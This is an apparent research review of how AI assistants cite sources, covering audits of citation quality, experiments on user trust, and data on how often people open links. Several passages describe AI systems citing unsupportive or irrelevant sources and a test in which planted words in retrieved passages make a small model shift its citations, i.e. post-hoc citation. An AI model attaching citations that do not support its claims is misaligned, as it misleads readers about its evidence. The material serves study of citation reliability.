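Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, examined 1,517 references from nine AI systems, collected in July 2025. They used a checklist from library teaching that gives a source up to four points each for being current, relevant, authoritative, accurate and objective. ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average score, 15.48 out of 20, and Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS had the lowest, 11.65. Small differences between systems mean little because one author scored the references and then agreed on the final scores with the other.

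Alibaba's Qwen3 had the second-highest score for authority, at 3.22 out of 4, but the lowest for relevance, at 2.03. A reputable publisher's name next to a claim therefore doesn't show that the cited page is relevant to it.

The EBU's journalists rated whether sources supported the answers, not whether the sources were reliable, but they recorded many examples of poor sources. Gemini used a satirical radio segment to answer a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and cited an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers and found that 58% were Wikipedia pages. The Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations" that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. These examples show that such problems can occur, but don't measure how common they are.

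A more recent audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, covered 168 answers from seven chatbots to questions about US elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that in the audit, published in September 2026, 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looks like a local newspaper but has ties to a political group. Only one answer told the reader that a cited site was partisan. NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it benefits from findings like this. Still, a reader could easily miss the problem, because the link works, the page may well contain the claim, and the site looks like local news.

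### Did the assistant use the source?

An assistant can add a citation to an answer it already had, and that citation looks the same as one to a source it actually used. To tell them apart, researchers alter the sources and observe the effect on the citations. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated and improved a test of this kind devised by Wallat and colleagues.

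Researchers had a model answer a question from five numbered passages and cite one passage for each sentence. They then copied four words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

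On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of the time, or about one time in eight overall. On a fourth set, based on other web pages, it moved only 2.9% of the time. The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024.

Khan and Bhuyan's main improvement was to check how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. This mattered a great deal in one version of the test, where they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because the researchers had picked passages that the model was already citing, so the high rates aren't evidence of careless citation. Wallat and colleagues' 57% came from a larger model and had no such control, so it isn't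 comparable with the newer rates.

Training a model to find correct answers did not help. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more. The study could detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The lack of a large improvement makes sense because the reward did not depend on the citations.

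The test may not show that models ignore what they read, because a passage does contain slight evidence for an answer once the researchers have added words from that answer to it. The researchers also switched off the agents' own searching so that every model saw the same passages. The result is good evidence that small models can match citations to wording, but little evidence of how often today's commercial research assistants do it.

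### What a few checks can reveal

The audits describe averages over many answers. Someone with a single report in front of them may open a few links to get a sense of its quality. Suppose it has 40 citations, of which 30 are sound and 10 are faulty, and the reader opens three at random. The chance that all three are sound is

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 ≈ 0.41

So the reader has a 41% chance of finding no bad citations in a report where a quarter of them are bad. The table gives the same calculation for other reports with 40 citations.

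| Faulty citations out of 40 | Chance of seeing no fault in 3 | Chance of seeing no fault in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 85% | 56% |
| 4 | 72% | 30% |
| 10 | 41% | 4% |
| 20 | 12% | Under 0.1% |

If a reader opens three links and finds no faults, it is unlikely that half the report's citations are faulty, but three links are too few to reliably tell a report with two faulty citations from one with ten. Opening ten links works much better but takes more than three times the effort.

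These figures assume that the reader recognises every fault, which is realistic for a dead link but not for a page on the right topic that lacks the number it is cited for. If the reader notices only half of the faults in the links they open, the chance of seeing none in three links rises from 41% to 67% for a report with ten faults. Finding a fault is more informative than not finding one. A reader who opens three links has a 15% chance of hitting a fault if the report has two, and a 59% chance if it has ten, so even one bad link is a good reason to check more.

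## Experiments on how much people say they trust cited answers

In two experiments in March 2024, some people saw answers with links, others saw answers without, and everyone said how much they trusted what they read. In both, people trusted answers with citations slightly more. Both papers also conclude that even bad citations raise trust, but their data support this less well.

### Questions people chose themselves

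Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online and invited each to ask a chatbot ten questions about anything. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each participant saw the same number of citations with every answer, either none, one or five. The website found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer and taking the top results. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, it showed links from other participants' questions instead, so an answer about the moon could cite a page about taxes. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

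In this experiment, a "valid" link is one that Google returned for the answer, rather than a random one. The linked page may not support the answer.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher with either one or five citations than with none, but the difference between one and five was not significant. The increase was less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and ratings were already high without citations. Ding and colleagues had expected five citations to raise trust more than one, based on social proof, and suggest that one may be enough to confirm an answer.

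### Do random links raise trust?

According to the paper's abstract, the increase "held true even when the citations were random". The supplementary tables include a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while adjusting for others, such as age, education and politics. The estimated effect of having citations is +0.394 points and the effect of those citations being random is −0.268, which gives an estimated difference of +0.126 between random citations and none. The paper does not test whether this difference is distinguishable from zero, and a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that it could easily be due to chance.

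| Comparison | Difference in trust (points out of 10) | Tested directly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One citation against none | +0.37 | Yes, significant |
| Five citations against none | +0.44 | Yes, significant |
| Five citations against one | +0.07 | Yes, not significant |
| Random citations against valid ones | −0.27 | Yes, significant |
| Random citations against none | +0.13 | No |
| Random citations that the user checked, against none | −0.18 | Yes, not significant |

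The first three rows combine valid and random citations. The last row compares answers with random citations that people checked (average 7.55) to answers with no citations (average 7.73). This comparison doesn't settle the question either, because people who check an answer may have doubted it from the start, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an increase of about 0.2 points.

The regression also fits poorly with the plain averages. If valid citations added 0.39 points and random ones 0.13, people who saw citations should have rated answers about 0.28 points higher than people who saw none. The actual gap is 0.40, and adjusting for demographics shouldn't make that much difference in a randomized experiment. This may be because the analysis also labelled some people who saw no citations as "random". If so, the −0.268 figure isn't a clean comparison of random and valid links,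 and nobody can work out the effect of random links from it.

It is also unclear how most participants could have reacted to random links. Citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw a link's web address only if they hovered over its number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). If random links lowered trust only in those answers, their ratings would have to fall by about 2.7 points on average to produce an overall loss of 0.27 points. But checked answers with random links scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Someone who found a bad link might also have trusted later answers less, but Ding and colleagues compared the three ratings before each check with the three after it and found no significant drop.

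The lower trust in answers with random links may therefore be largely due to chance. If so, random links would have raised trust about as much as valid ones, as social proof predicts. The abstract's claim would then be correct, even though the tables don't establish it.

### Does checking lower trust?

Ding and colleagues also report that trust fell when participants checked citations, and they connect this to the theory that trusting means not checking. The result is a correlation, since participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to. Later ratings did not drop, which fits this explanation better than the idea that checking reduced trust in the chatbot.

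Hovering over a citation number is also a loose measure of checking. It shows the link's address but not the page, so a reader can notice that a link is irrelevant but not that a relevant page lacks the claim. Some of these checks may have been accidents. Among people who saw five citations, 59 of 101 checked at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. Five links give a reader more to look at, but the cursor is also more likely to pass over one of them by accident.

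### The same answers with and without references

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults the same nine answers, taken from Google's AI search summaries, so that people would not read different answers as they do when they ask their own questions. The topics included gun control, immigration, inflation and vaccines. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable references, and another 814 saw the same text without them. The remaining participants saw versions with other features or with a label saying that the text did not come from AI. Everyone rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a 7-point scale, and the study measured trust as the average of these five ratings. Participants also rated how willing they were to share each answer with a friend.

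References had small effects, raising trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share by 0.12. People were 0.14 points more willing to share the same text when they believed it did not come from AI, so adding references nearly offset the effect of the AI label on sharing.

These small effects are less certain than they first appear, because the main analysis treated each person's nine ratings as if they came from nine different people, which exaggerates the evidence. Li and Aral also ran a check that avoids most of this problem. They randomly reshuffled who belonged to which group and measured how often an equally large effect appeared, which was 3.0% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Both results pass the usual 5% threshold, but the margins of error are about twice as wide as in the main analysis.

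The regression by Ding and colleagues has the same weakness, because it uses ten ratings from each person without such a check. If its margins of error also doubled, the overall effect of citations would be barely significant, and the difference between random and valid links would no longer be significant.

Li and Aral found that references significantly affected trust on only three of the nine topics: whether AI will replace jobs, civilian oversight of the police, and government policy on inflation. References may also have affected trust on the other six. With about 800 people per group, an effect of 0.09 points has roughly a one-in-three chance of reaching significance on any one topic, so we would expect about three significant results out of nine even if references worked equally well on all of them. A separate test did find that the effect varied by topic, but we can't tell why from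 this experiment.

References also had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on people who had never worked in technology. Frequent AI users responded to references about as much as everyone else, which is some reason to think the result still applies even though many more people use AI now than in 2024.

### What the invalid links tested

Li and Aral gave each person in the group that saw references a random mix of answers with valid links and answers with an invalid one. They left out two topics because the original answers already had faulty references. The invalid link was broken for five of the remaining seven topics and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with an invalid link, which was not a significant difference.

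This was a mild test because the researchers replaced only one link in each altered answer. The margin of error also allows for a loss of up to about 0.05 points, half the total gain from references. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an answer full of broken links would earn as much trust as one with good links.

Readers also had to click a link to discover that it was broken, and few seem to have done so. The group with references made only about a third of a click more per page than the group without, and spent six seconds longer on each page. These figures include any clicks on the rating form, so they don't show how many sources people opened. Invalid links had no measurable effect on time or clicks. People spent the longest on the first answer they saw, but an invalid link there did not measurably lower their trust in that answer or the ones that followed.

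The result could mean that people don't care whether references work, or that they didn't check. The two explanations would call for different remedies. Automatically removing dead links would help people who don't check. For people who check but don't care, it would make the answer more reliable but wouldn't make them better at judging which answers to trust.

### Showing uncertainty as well as sources

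Another group in the same experiment saw answers with colored highlighting instead of references. Green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points and willingness to share by 0.18. Some answers had both colors and others only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone.

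Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowered trust even when it included green, but their averages suggest this effect was weak at most. If about half of the highlighted answers had only orange, an overall drop of 0.16 and a gap of 0.34 between the two kinds of highlighted answers would mean that people trusted the two-color answers about as much as plain ones. Lower trust is also not necessarily a bad result here, because orange marked statements for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence, so readers had good reason to be more doubtful.

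*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compared several ways of indicating how reliable a chatbot's answer is. Before learning whether the answers were correct, people trusted those with a confidence label most, those with a source label second most, and those with a confidence percentage least. The differences were small. Trust was about 0.16 standard deviations higher for answers with source labels than for those with percentages.

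People might also be more likely to open the sources when a chatbot admits uncertainty. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park) tested this in a pilot study with six people, who answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and half came with a working link to an unrelated page. Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the chatbot began with "I'm not sure", compared with 30% otherwise. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

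That is a large difference, but the study is tiny and some of its figures are odd. Its totals imply that when participants did not open the source, they adopted about 99% of the answers with unrelated sources but only 62% of those with matching ones. Participants who hadn't looked should have had little basis for telling the two apart. The study also measured whether people adopted answers, not how much they said they trusted them. It is most useful for suggesting that people can react strongly to a bad source once something prompts them to look, which would help explain why bad links did so little harm in the larger experiments.

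### When citations make little difference

People may care less about citations when they already have a view on the question. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) showed liberals and conservatives screenshots of chatbot answers on divisive topics such as abortion and gun laws. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to answer as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, with three citations or none. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the chatbot's performance 0.55 points higher and its morality 0.97 points higher when its answers agreed with their politics than when they challenged them. They rated it about as highly for moderate answers as for answers that agreed with them. Citations had no significant effect on either rating.

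With only 66 people in the analysis, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.09 points. Participants also saw only screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources. The results still suggest that on political questions, agreement matters much more than citations. This may be why participants in Ding and colleagues' study trusted answers to political questions more, by about 0.3 points out of 10. They wrote the questions themselves and may have phrased them in ways that invited answers they already agreed with.

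Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, found a similar limit on questions of taste and opinion. They asked 21 crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more, then asked again after adding truthful information about where each answer came from or what it left out. Participants chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons at first and in 165 with this information. Some wrote that sources could decide the matter on factual questions but were unnecessary on subjective ones.

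In this experiment, information about sources did lead people to trust the better answers more. But this was easy because some of the weaker answers were plainly labelled as having no traceable origin, while a commercial research assistant usually attaches links to good and bad answers alike. The evidence is also limited, because six of the workers made 60% of the comparisons.

Whether an assistant cites sources may affect trust more than how it displays them. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with the help of an AI that cited web pages. The sources appeared in a collapsible list, in pop-up cards, below the answer or in a sidebar. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the four designs. Every participant saw citations, so the experiment didn't measure how much people would trust the AI without them.

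In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot in Microsoft's web browser. Participants found answers more trustworthy when they had citations, but didn't feel a need to check them. This is consistent with people treating a citation as an endorsement, and with the low number of checks in the larger experiments. Twenty people are too few to show how common this attitude is.

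### From bad links to false confidence

*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), a later paper, says the results of the experiment with nine fixed answers imply that "AI designs can increase trust in inaccurate and hallucinated information". This could well be true, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers varied whether the links were valid and kept the text of each answer the same, so a participant could trust an accurate answer with a broken link without accepting a false claim.

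The broader conclusion also depends on the assumption that references raise trust in wrong answers about as much as in right ones. That is plausible if people take the links as a sign of quality and never open them. But readers may notice that a wrong answer contradicts something they know or contains details that don't fit together, and they can then use the links to check it.

Two of the nine answers in the experiment were accidentally wrong. The answer on fighting inflation included measures for fighting deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer on vaccines recommended a tetanus booster every ten years for adults aged 19 to 26, although the page it cited gave a much wider age range. References significantly raised trust in the inflation answer, even though the title of one source revealed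 the mistake, but had no significant effect on trust in the vaccine answer.

The inflation result is the closest either large experiment comes to showing false confidence. But it concerns a single answer, and the researchers had no correct version to compare it with, so references might have raised trust in a correct answer by more, by less or by the same amount. In a different setting, *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that citations tended to make people rate correct claims about data as more accurate and incorrect ones as less accurate, so citations can raise average trust without raising trust in wrong answers.

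## Experiments on whether sources help people reject wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues from Princeton and Microsoft compared how often people adopted right and wrong answers with and without sources. They first ran a small study of how people use ChatGPT, then a larger experiment.

### Sixteen people thinking aloud

In June 2024, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. They could send it as many messages as they liked and open any source it gave them, but they couldn't search the web on their own.

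ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in 9. Their average confidence was 6.15 out of 7 when they agreed with a wrong answer and 5.97 when they agreed with a right one, so they had little sense of which answers were wrong.

Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. Only 3 of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. For example, one participant had to work out how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong.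 The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and noticed the mistake. But in 4 other cases, participants checked the sources and still agreed with a wrong answer.

### Adding sources to right and wrong answers

Kim and colleagues recruited people online for the experiment and analysed the answers of 308 of them. They preregistered the study, publishing their analysis plan before collecting the data. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI. Theta's answers were either right or wrong, came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and came with or without three clickable sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, on different questions, and never learned whether an answer was right.

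The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The gap is the rate when Theta was right minus the rate when it was wrong, so a larger gap means people were better at telling Theta's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) | Questions people got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
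| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 51.5% |

When answers came without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and cut agreement with wrong ones by 10. The increase for right answers was not significant by itself, but the difference between the two effects was. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers.

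The gap was negative without sources because the researchers chose 12 questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. On questions like these, the wrong answer tends to sound right. Sources only just overcame this disadvantage. With sources alone, people got 52.6% of the questions right, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

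Research assistants write reports full of explanation, so the most relevant comparison for them is between the second and fourth rows, where adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that 6-point drop is also about 6 points. The headline result for sources alone therefore probably overstates how much links would help someone reading a long, fluent report.

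Leaving out the explanation isn't clearly better either. Theta was right only half the time, and people adopted more right answers when they had both explanations and sources. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate assistant, people would get more questions right with both features than with sources alone once its accuracy passed about 57%. At 90% accuracy, they would get 74% right with both, 69% with sources alone, and 90% by always agreeing with the assistant.

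### More confident in the wrong answer

Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources also raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. When Theta was right, confidence rose more, from 4.55 to 5.50.

Some of the extra confidence on wrong answers may have been justified, because the average includes people who used the sources to reject Theta's answer. But the sources probably also made many people more confident in a wrong answer. If confidence among those who agreed with Theta had stayed at 4.92, those who disagreed would have needed to average about 6.5 out of 7 to raise the overall figure to 5.43, which is unlikely.

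They also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. Participants could write a follow-up question for Theta or say that they were satisfied. They wrote one for 65% of the wrong answers that had neither feature, 47% of those with sources and 26% of those with both. A participant in *When Should I Trust This?* said of a link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

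People can miss or ignore warnings much more obvious than a conflict with a source. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. This comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

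### Why the sources helped

The sources in this experiment were unusually good. Kim and colleagues got them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. A wrong answer therefore usually came with pages that could contradict it, even though the researchers had asked Perplexity why that answer was correct. Most web pages agree on simple facts such as Brazil's population, so even a one-sided request brings up the right figure.

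Several results suggest that people used the sources to catch errors. When answers came without explanations, people with sources spent about 30 seconds longer on a wrong answer but only 11 seconds longer on a right one, which makes sense if some of them were trying to resolve a conflict. In their comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when the sources disagreed with it. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but opened none and 19.5% for people who had no sources.

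People who opened a source may already have been more careful, but they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. They may have opened a page without finding the relevant sentence, or opened the least useful of the three sources.

Another 29 participants said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. That could have made sourced answers more popular by comparison, since everyone saw answers with and without sources. But it should affect right and wrong answers about equally, so it doesn't explain why people got better at telling them apart.

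In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people handle AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) interpret the experiment in terms of effort. In their view, sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the theory that sources help by making checking easier.

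### When the source agrees with the wrong answer

Readers can't catch a mistake by checking a source that contains the same mistake. If an assistant takes a wrong figure from a web page and cites that page, a careful reader will open the link, find the figure and become more confident in it. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a paper on citation failures in AI search, points out that an answer faithful to an unsuitable source looks the same as a trustworthy one.

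The audits found that cited pages often don't support the claims, which a reader can discover by opening the link. As assistants get better at matching claims to sources, a larger share of the remaining errors will come from the sources themselves. Assistants would then make fewer errors overall, but readers would catch a smaller proportion of them by checking citations.

Kim and colleagues did not test wrong or irrelevant sources, and they warn that bad ones could make matters worse. The closest evidence comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), in which 46 physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. Each answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before deciding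 whether to change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They all saw the citations, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the citations, the AI's answer or a second look at the question. But the physicians' judgments about the passages strongly predicted what they did when they and the AI disagreed.

| | At least one passage seemed to support the AI | No passage seemed to support the AI |
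| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had looked at every passage, with the relevant sentences already highlighted, so a failure to check doesn't explain these errors. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians mistook passages on the right topic for passages that established the answer.

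The figures for wrong answers come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians also rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded might have rated the passages as more supportive. The ratings would then partly reflect the decision to switch rather than cause it.

Deferring to the AI was still usually sensible when a passage seemed to support its answer. Among the disagreements in the table, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases (84%) when a passage seemed supportive and in 50 of 75 (67%) when none did. A physician who always switched to the AI's answer in those 144 cases would have been right more often than the physicians actually were. Apparent support was a useful signal on average, which is also why it was so damaging when it misled them.

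People without expertise may find it even harder to reject a wrong answer. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people answered health questions less accurately when the AI summary above their search results was wrong. They visited few of the pages listed below the summary.

### Search results next to the answer

Sources might be more useful if the assistant didn't choose them to match its answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Catch Me if You Search*, asking 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Each person saw three correct answers, three with a minor error and three with a major one. A control group saw only the answers. A second group also saw Google's top three results for each question, and a third ran the search themselves.

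| | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Top three results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of wrong answers without lowering those of correct ones. Showing the top results widened the gap in ratings between correct answers and those with minor errors from 0.32 to 0.62 points. Running the search widened it to 0.74, mainly because people then rated correct answers more highly. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI presents evidence that confirms its own answer.

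The results on screen did not make people significantly more confident in their ratings of wrong answers, unlike the sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This may be because the screen showed results for the question without presenting them as support for the answer.

As in that experiment, the evidence was good. About 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer, so the study provides little evidence about questions on which the web is often wrong. Even with this help, the average rating of answers with minor errors was above the midpoint of the scale. Participants also only rated the answers and didn't have to act on them.

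People who saw search results judged the AI's answers more accurately, but they rated the AI about 0.2 points lower overall than those who didn't, because they had noticed more of its mistakes. A company that evaluates its product by user satisfaction could easily conclude that the search results had made the product worse.

### Passages, whole documents and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They gave 162 people answers about three news articles on animal conservation, covering details such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and participants marked each one as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third had an explanation written by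 another language model.

Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences were not significant. But the groups made very different mistakes. The paper reports its results for wrong answers only in a chart, but they can be estimated from the averages if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
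| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 |

People with the paragraphs could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with the article, but they were more likely to reject both kinds. People with the explanation accepted nearly every answer. This didn't show in overall accuracy because most of the answers were right.

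Participants had a misleading reason to trust the explanation. The researchers told them that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. The result shows the danger of presenting a one-sided defence as an independent check. An AI that tried to find errors might do much better.

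The paragraphs may also be less reliable for complicated answers, because a few paragraphs can omit something important. When the answer required a list or a summary, people with the full article were the most accurate, though not significantly more so than people with the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues also dropped the results for articles on which people seemed to have ignored the supporting material, so the study measures how well each kind of material works for people who look at it.

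### Uncertainty displays and warnings

An assistant could also show readers which parts of an answer it is unsure about. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three uncertainty displays with 192 people, who answered eight hard medical questions. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Everyone could open links in the answers and search the web, and the groups differed only in the display. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each argument, a third saw red shading on uncertain words, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

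| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 |

None of the displays helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap looks smaller with a single score, but the differences between displays were not significant. The paper also gives a second, slightly different set of estimates, in which the group without a display has the largest gap.

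Shading individual words raised agreement by nearly 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so it didn't help people tell them apart. The argument diagram left agreement almost unchanged but made people less likely to open links or search. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking.

The researchers used the model's own estimates for the scores in the displays because current products could realistically show them. These estimates are often overconfident, and accurate ones might have made the displays more useful.

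Other warnings have had similar problems. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with help from an AI. Adding a disclaimer, highlighting uncertain words and only implying the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some cases. But these changes generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also became less willing to accept good advice.

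A warning works much better if it correctly identifies the error. This explains the large effect of citations in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, which tested 90 people on claims about website data. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), people gave incorrect claims an average of +1.63 with no evidence and −2.17 with citations. But the interface had marked the incorrect claims in red, along with the part of the evidence that contradicted them, and a system that can do this reliably could correct the claims instead.

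A third group in the same experiment provided a fairer test of evidence without warnings. They saw the computer code behind each claim and its output, with nothing marked. They rated incorrect claims at +0.03 on average, and their ratings of correct claims were also better than those of people with no evidence (2.40 compared with 1.11). Many participants had only basic coding skills, so evidence can apparently help even when it is hard to read. However, they had volunteered for a task about judging accuracy, and people reading a report for their own purposes may not try as hard.

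### What better judgment costs in time

Only some of these studies measured time. In the table, the times for Kim and colleagues are averages over right and wrong answers, while those for Irons and colleagues include only the answers that people judged correctly.

| Change in design | Gap between right and wrong answers (points) | Time per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues: add sources to a bare answer | −11 to +5 | 58 to 79 seconds |
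| Kim and colleagues: add sources to an explained answer | −5 to +3 | 64 to 82 seconds |
| Irons and colleagues: replace the full article with three paragraphs | No change | 46 to 33 seconds |
| Irons and colleagues: replace the full article with an AI explanation | 65 to 39 | 46 to 25 seconds |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: add an uncertainty display | No significant change | No significant change |

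Sources took time to use. Adding them to 100 answers without explanations would take people about 35 more minutes and lead to about eight more correct decisions, or a little over four minutes for each. For answers that already had explanations, each extra correct decision would take about eight minutes. That time is worth spending on a medical or financial question, but not on trivia. Each extra correct decision would also take longer as assistants improved, because people would spend most of the added time on answers that were already right.

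The three paragraphs did best on this measure, since they saved 13 seconds per answer with no apparent loss of judgment. The AI explanation would save more time, about 34 minutes per 100 answers compared with the full article, but readers would miss about 18 errors instead of 8. These results favour citations to exact passages over links to whole pages, at least for readers who look at them.

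## How often people check the sources

Most people open few of the sources an AI assistant cites. Estimates of how often they check an answer range from 1% to about two-thirds, mainly because researchers count different things as checking. Some count only clicks on cited links, some count visits to any outside website, and some ask people what they usually do.

### Clicks in everyday use

The lowest estimate is for Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18% of their searches produced a summary, and people clicked on one of its cited links in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a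 summary, and were also more likely to stop browsing altogether (26% compared with 16%).

The 1% figure in Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* is approximate. The researchers may have missed some clicks because they collected the summaries in April, some weeks after the searches, and counted only the first three links in each. They may also have counted too many, because when a link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click on the summary.

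People who see an AI search summary tend to ask different kinds of questions, which could explain part of the difference in clicks. But in a two-week experiment with 1,000 users, Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries did reduce clicks on ordinary results (*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, 2026).

Newspaper readers open sources more often. In October and November 2024, the Washington Post tested placing an AI answer, with links to up to five of its articles, above the search results on its website. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records of 37,561 readers. Readers in the group with AI answers opened a cited article straight after 14.3% of searches.

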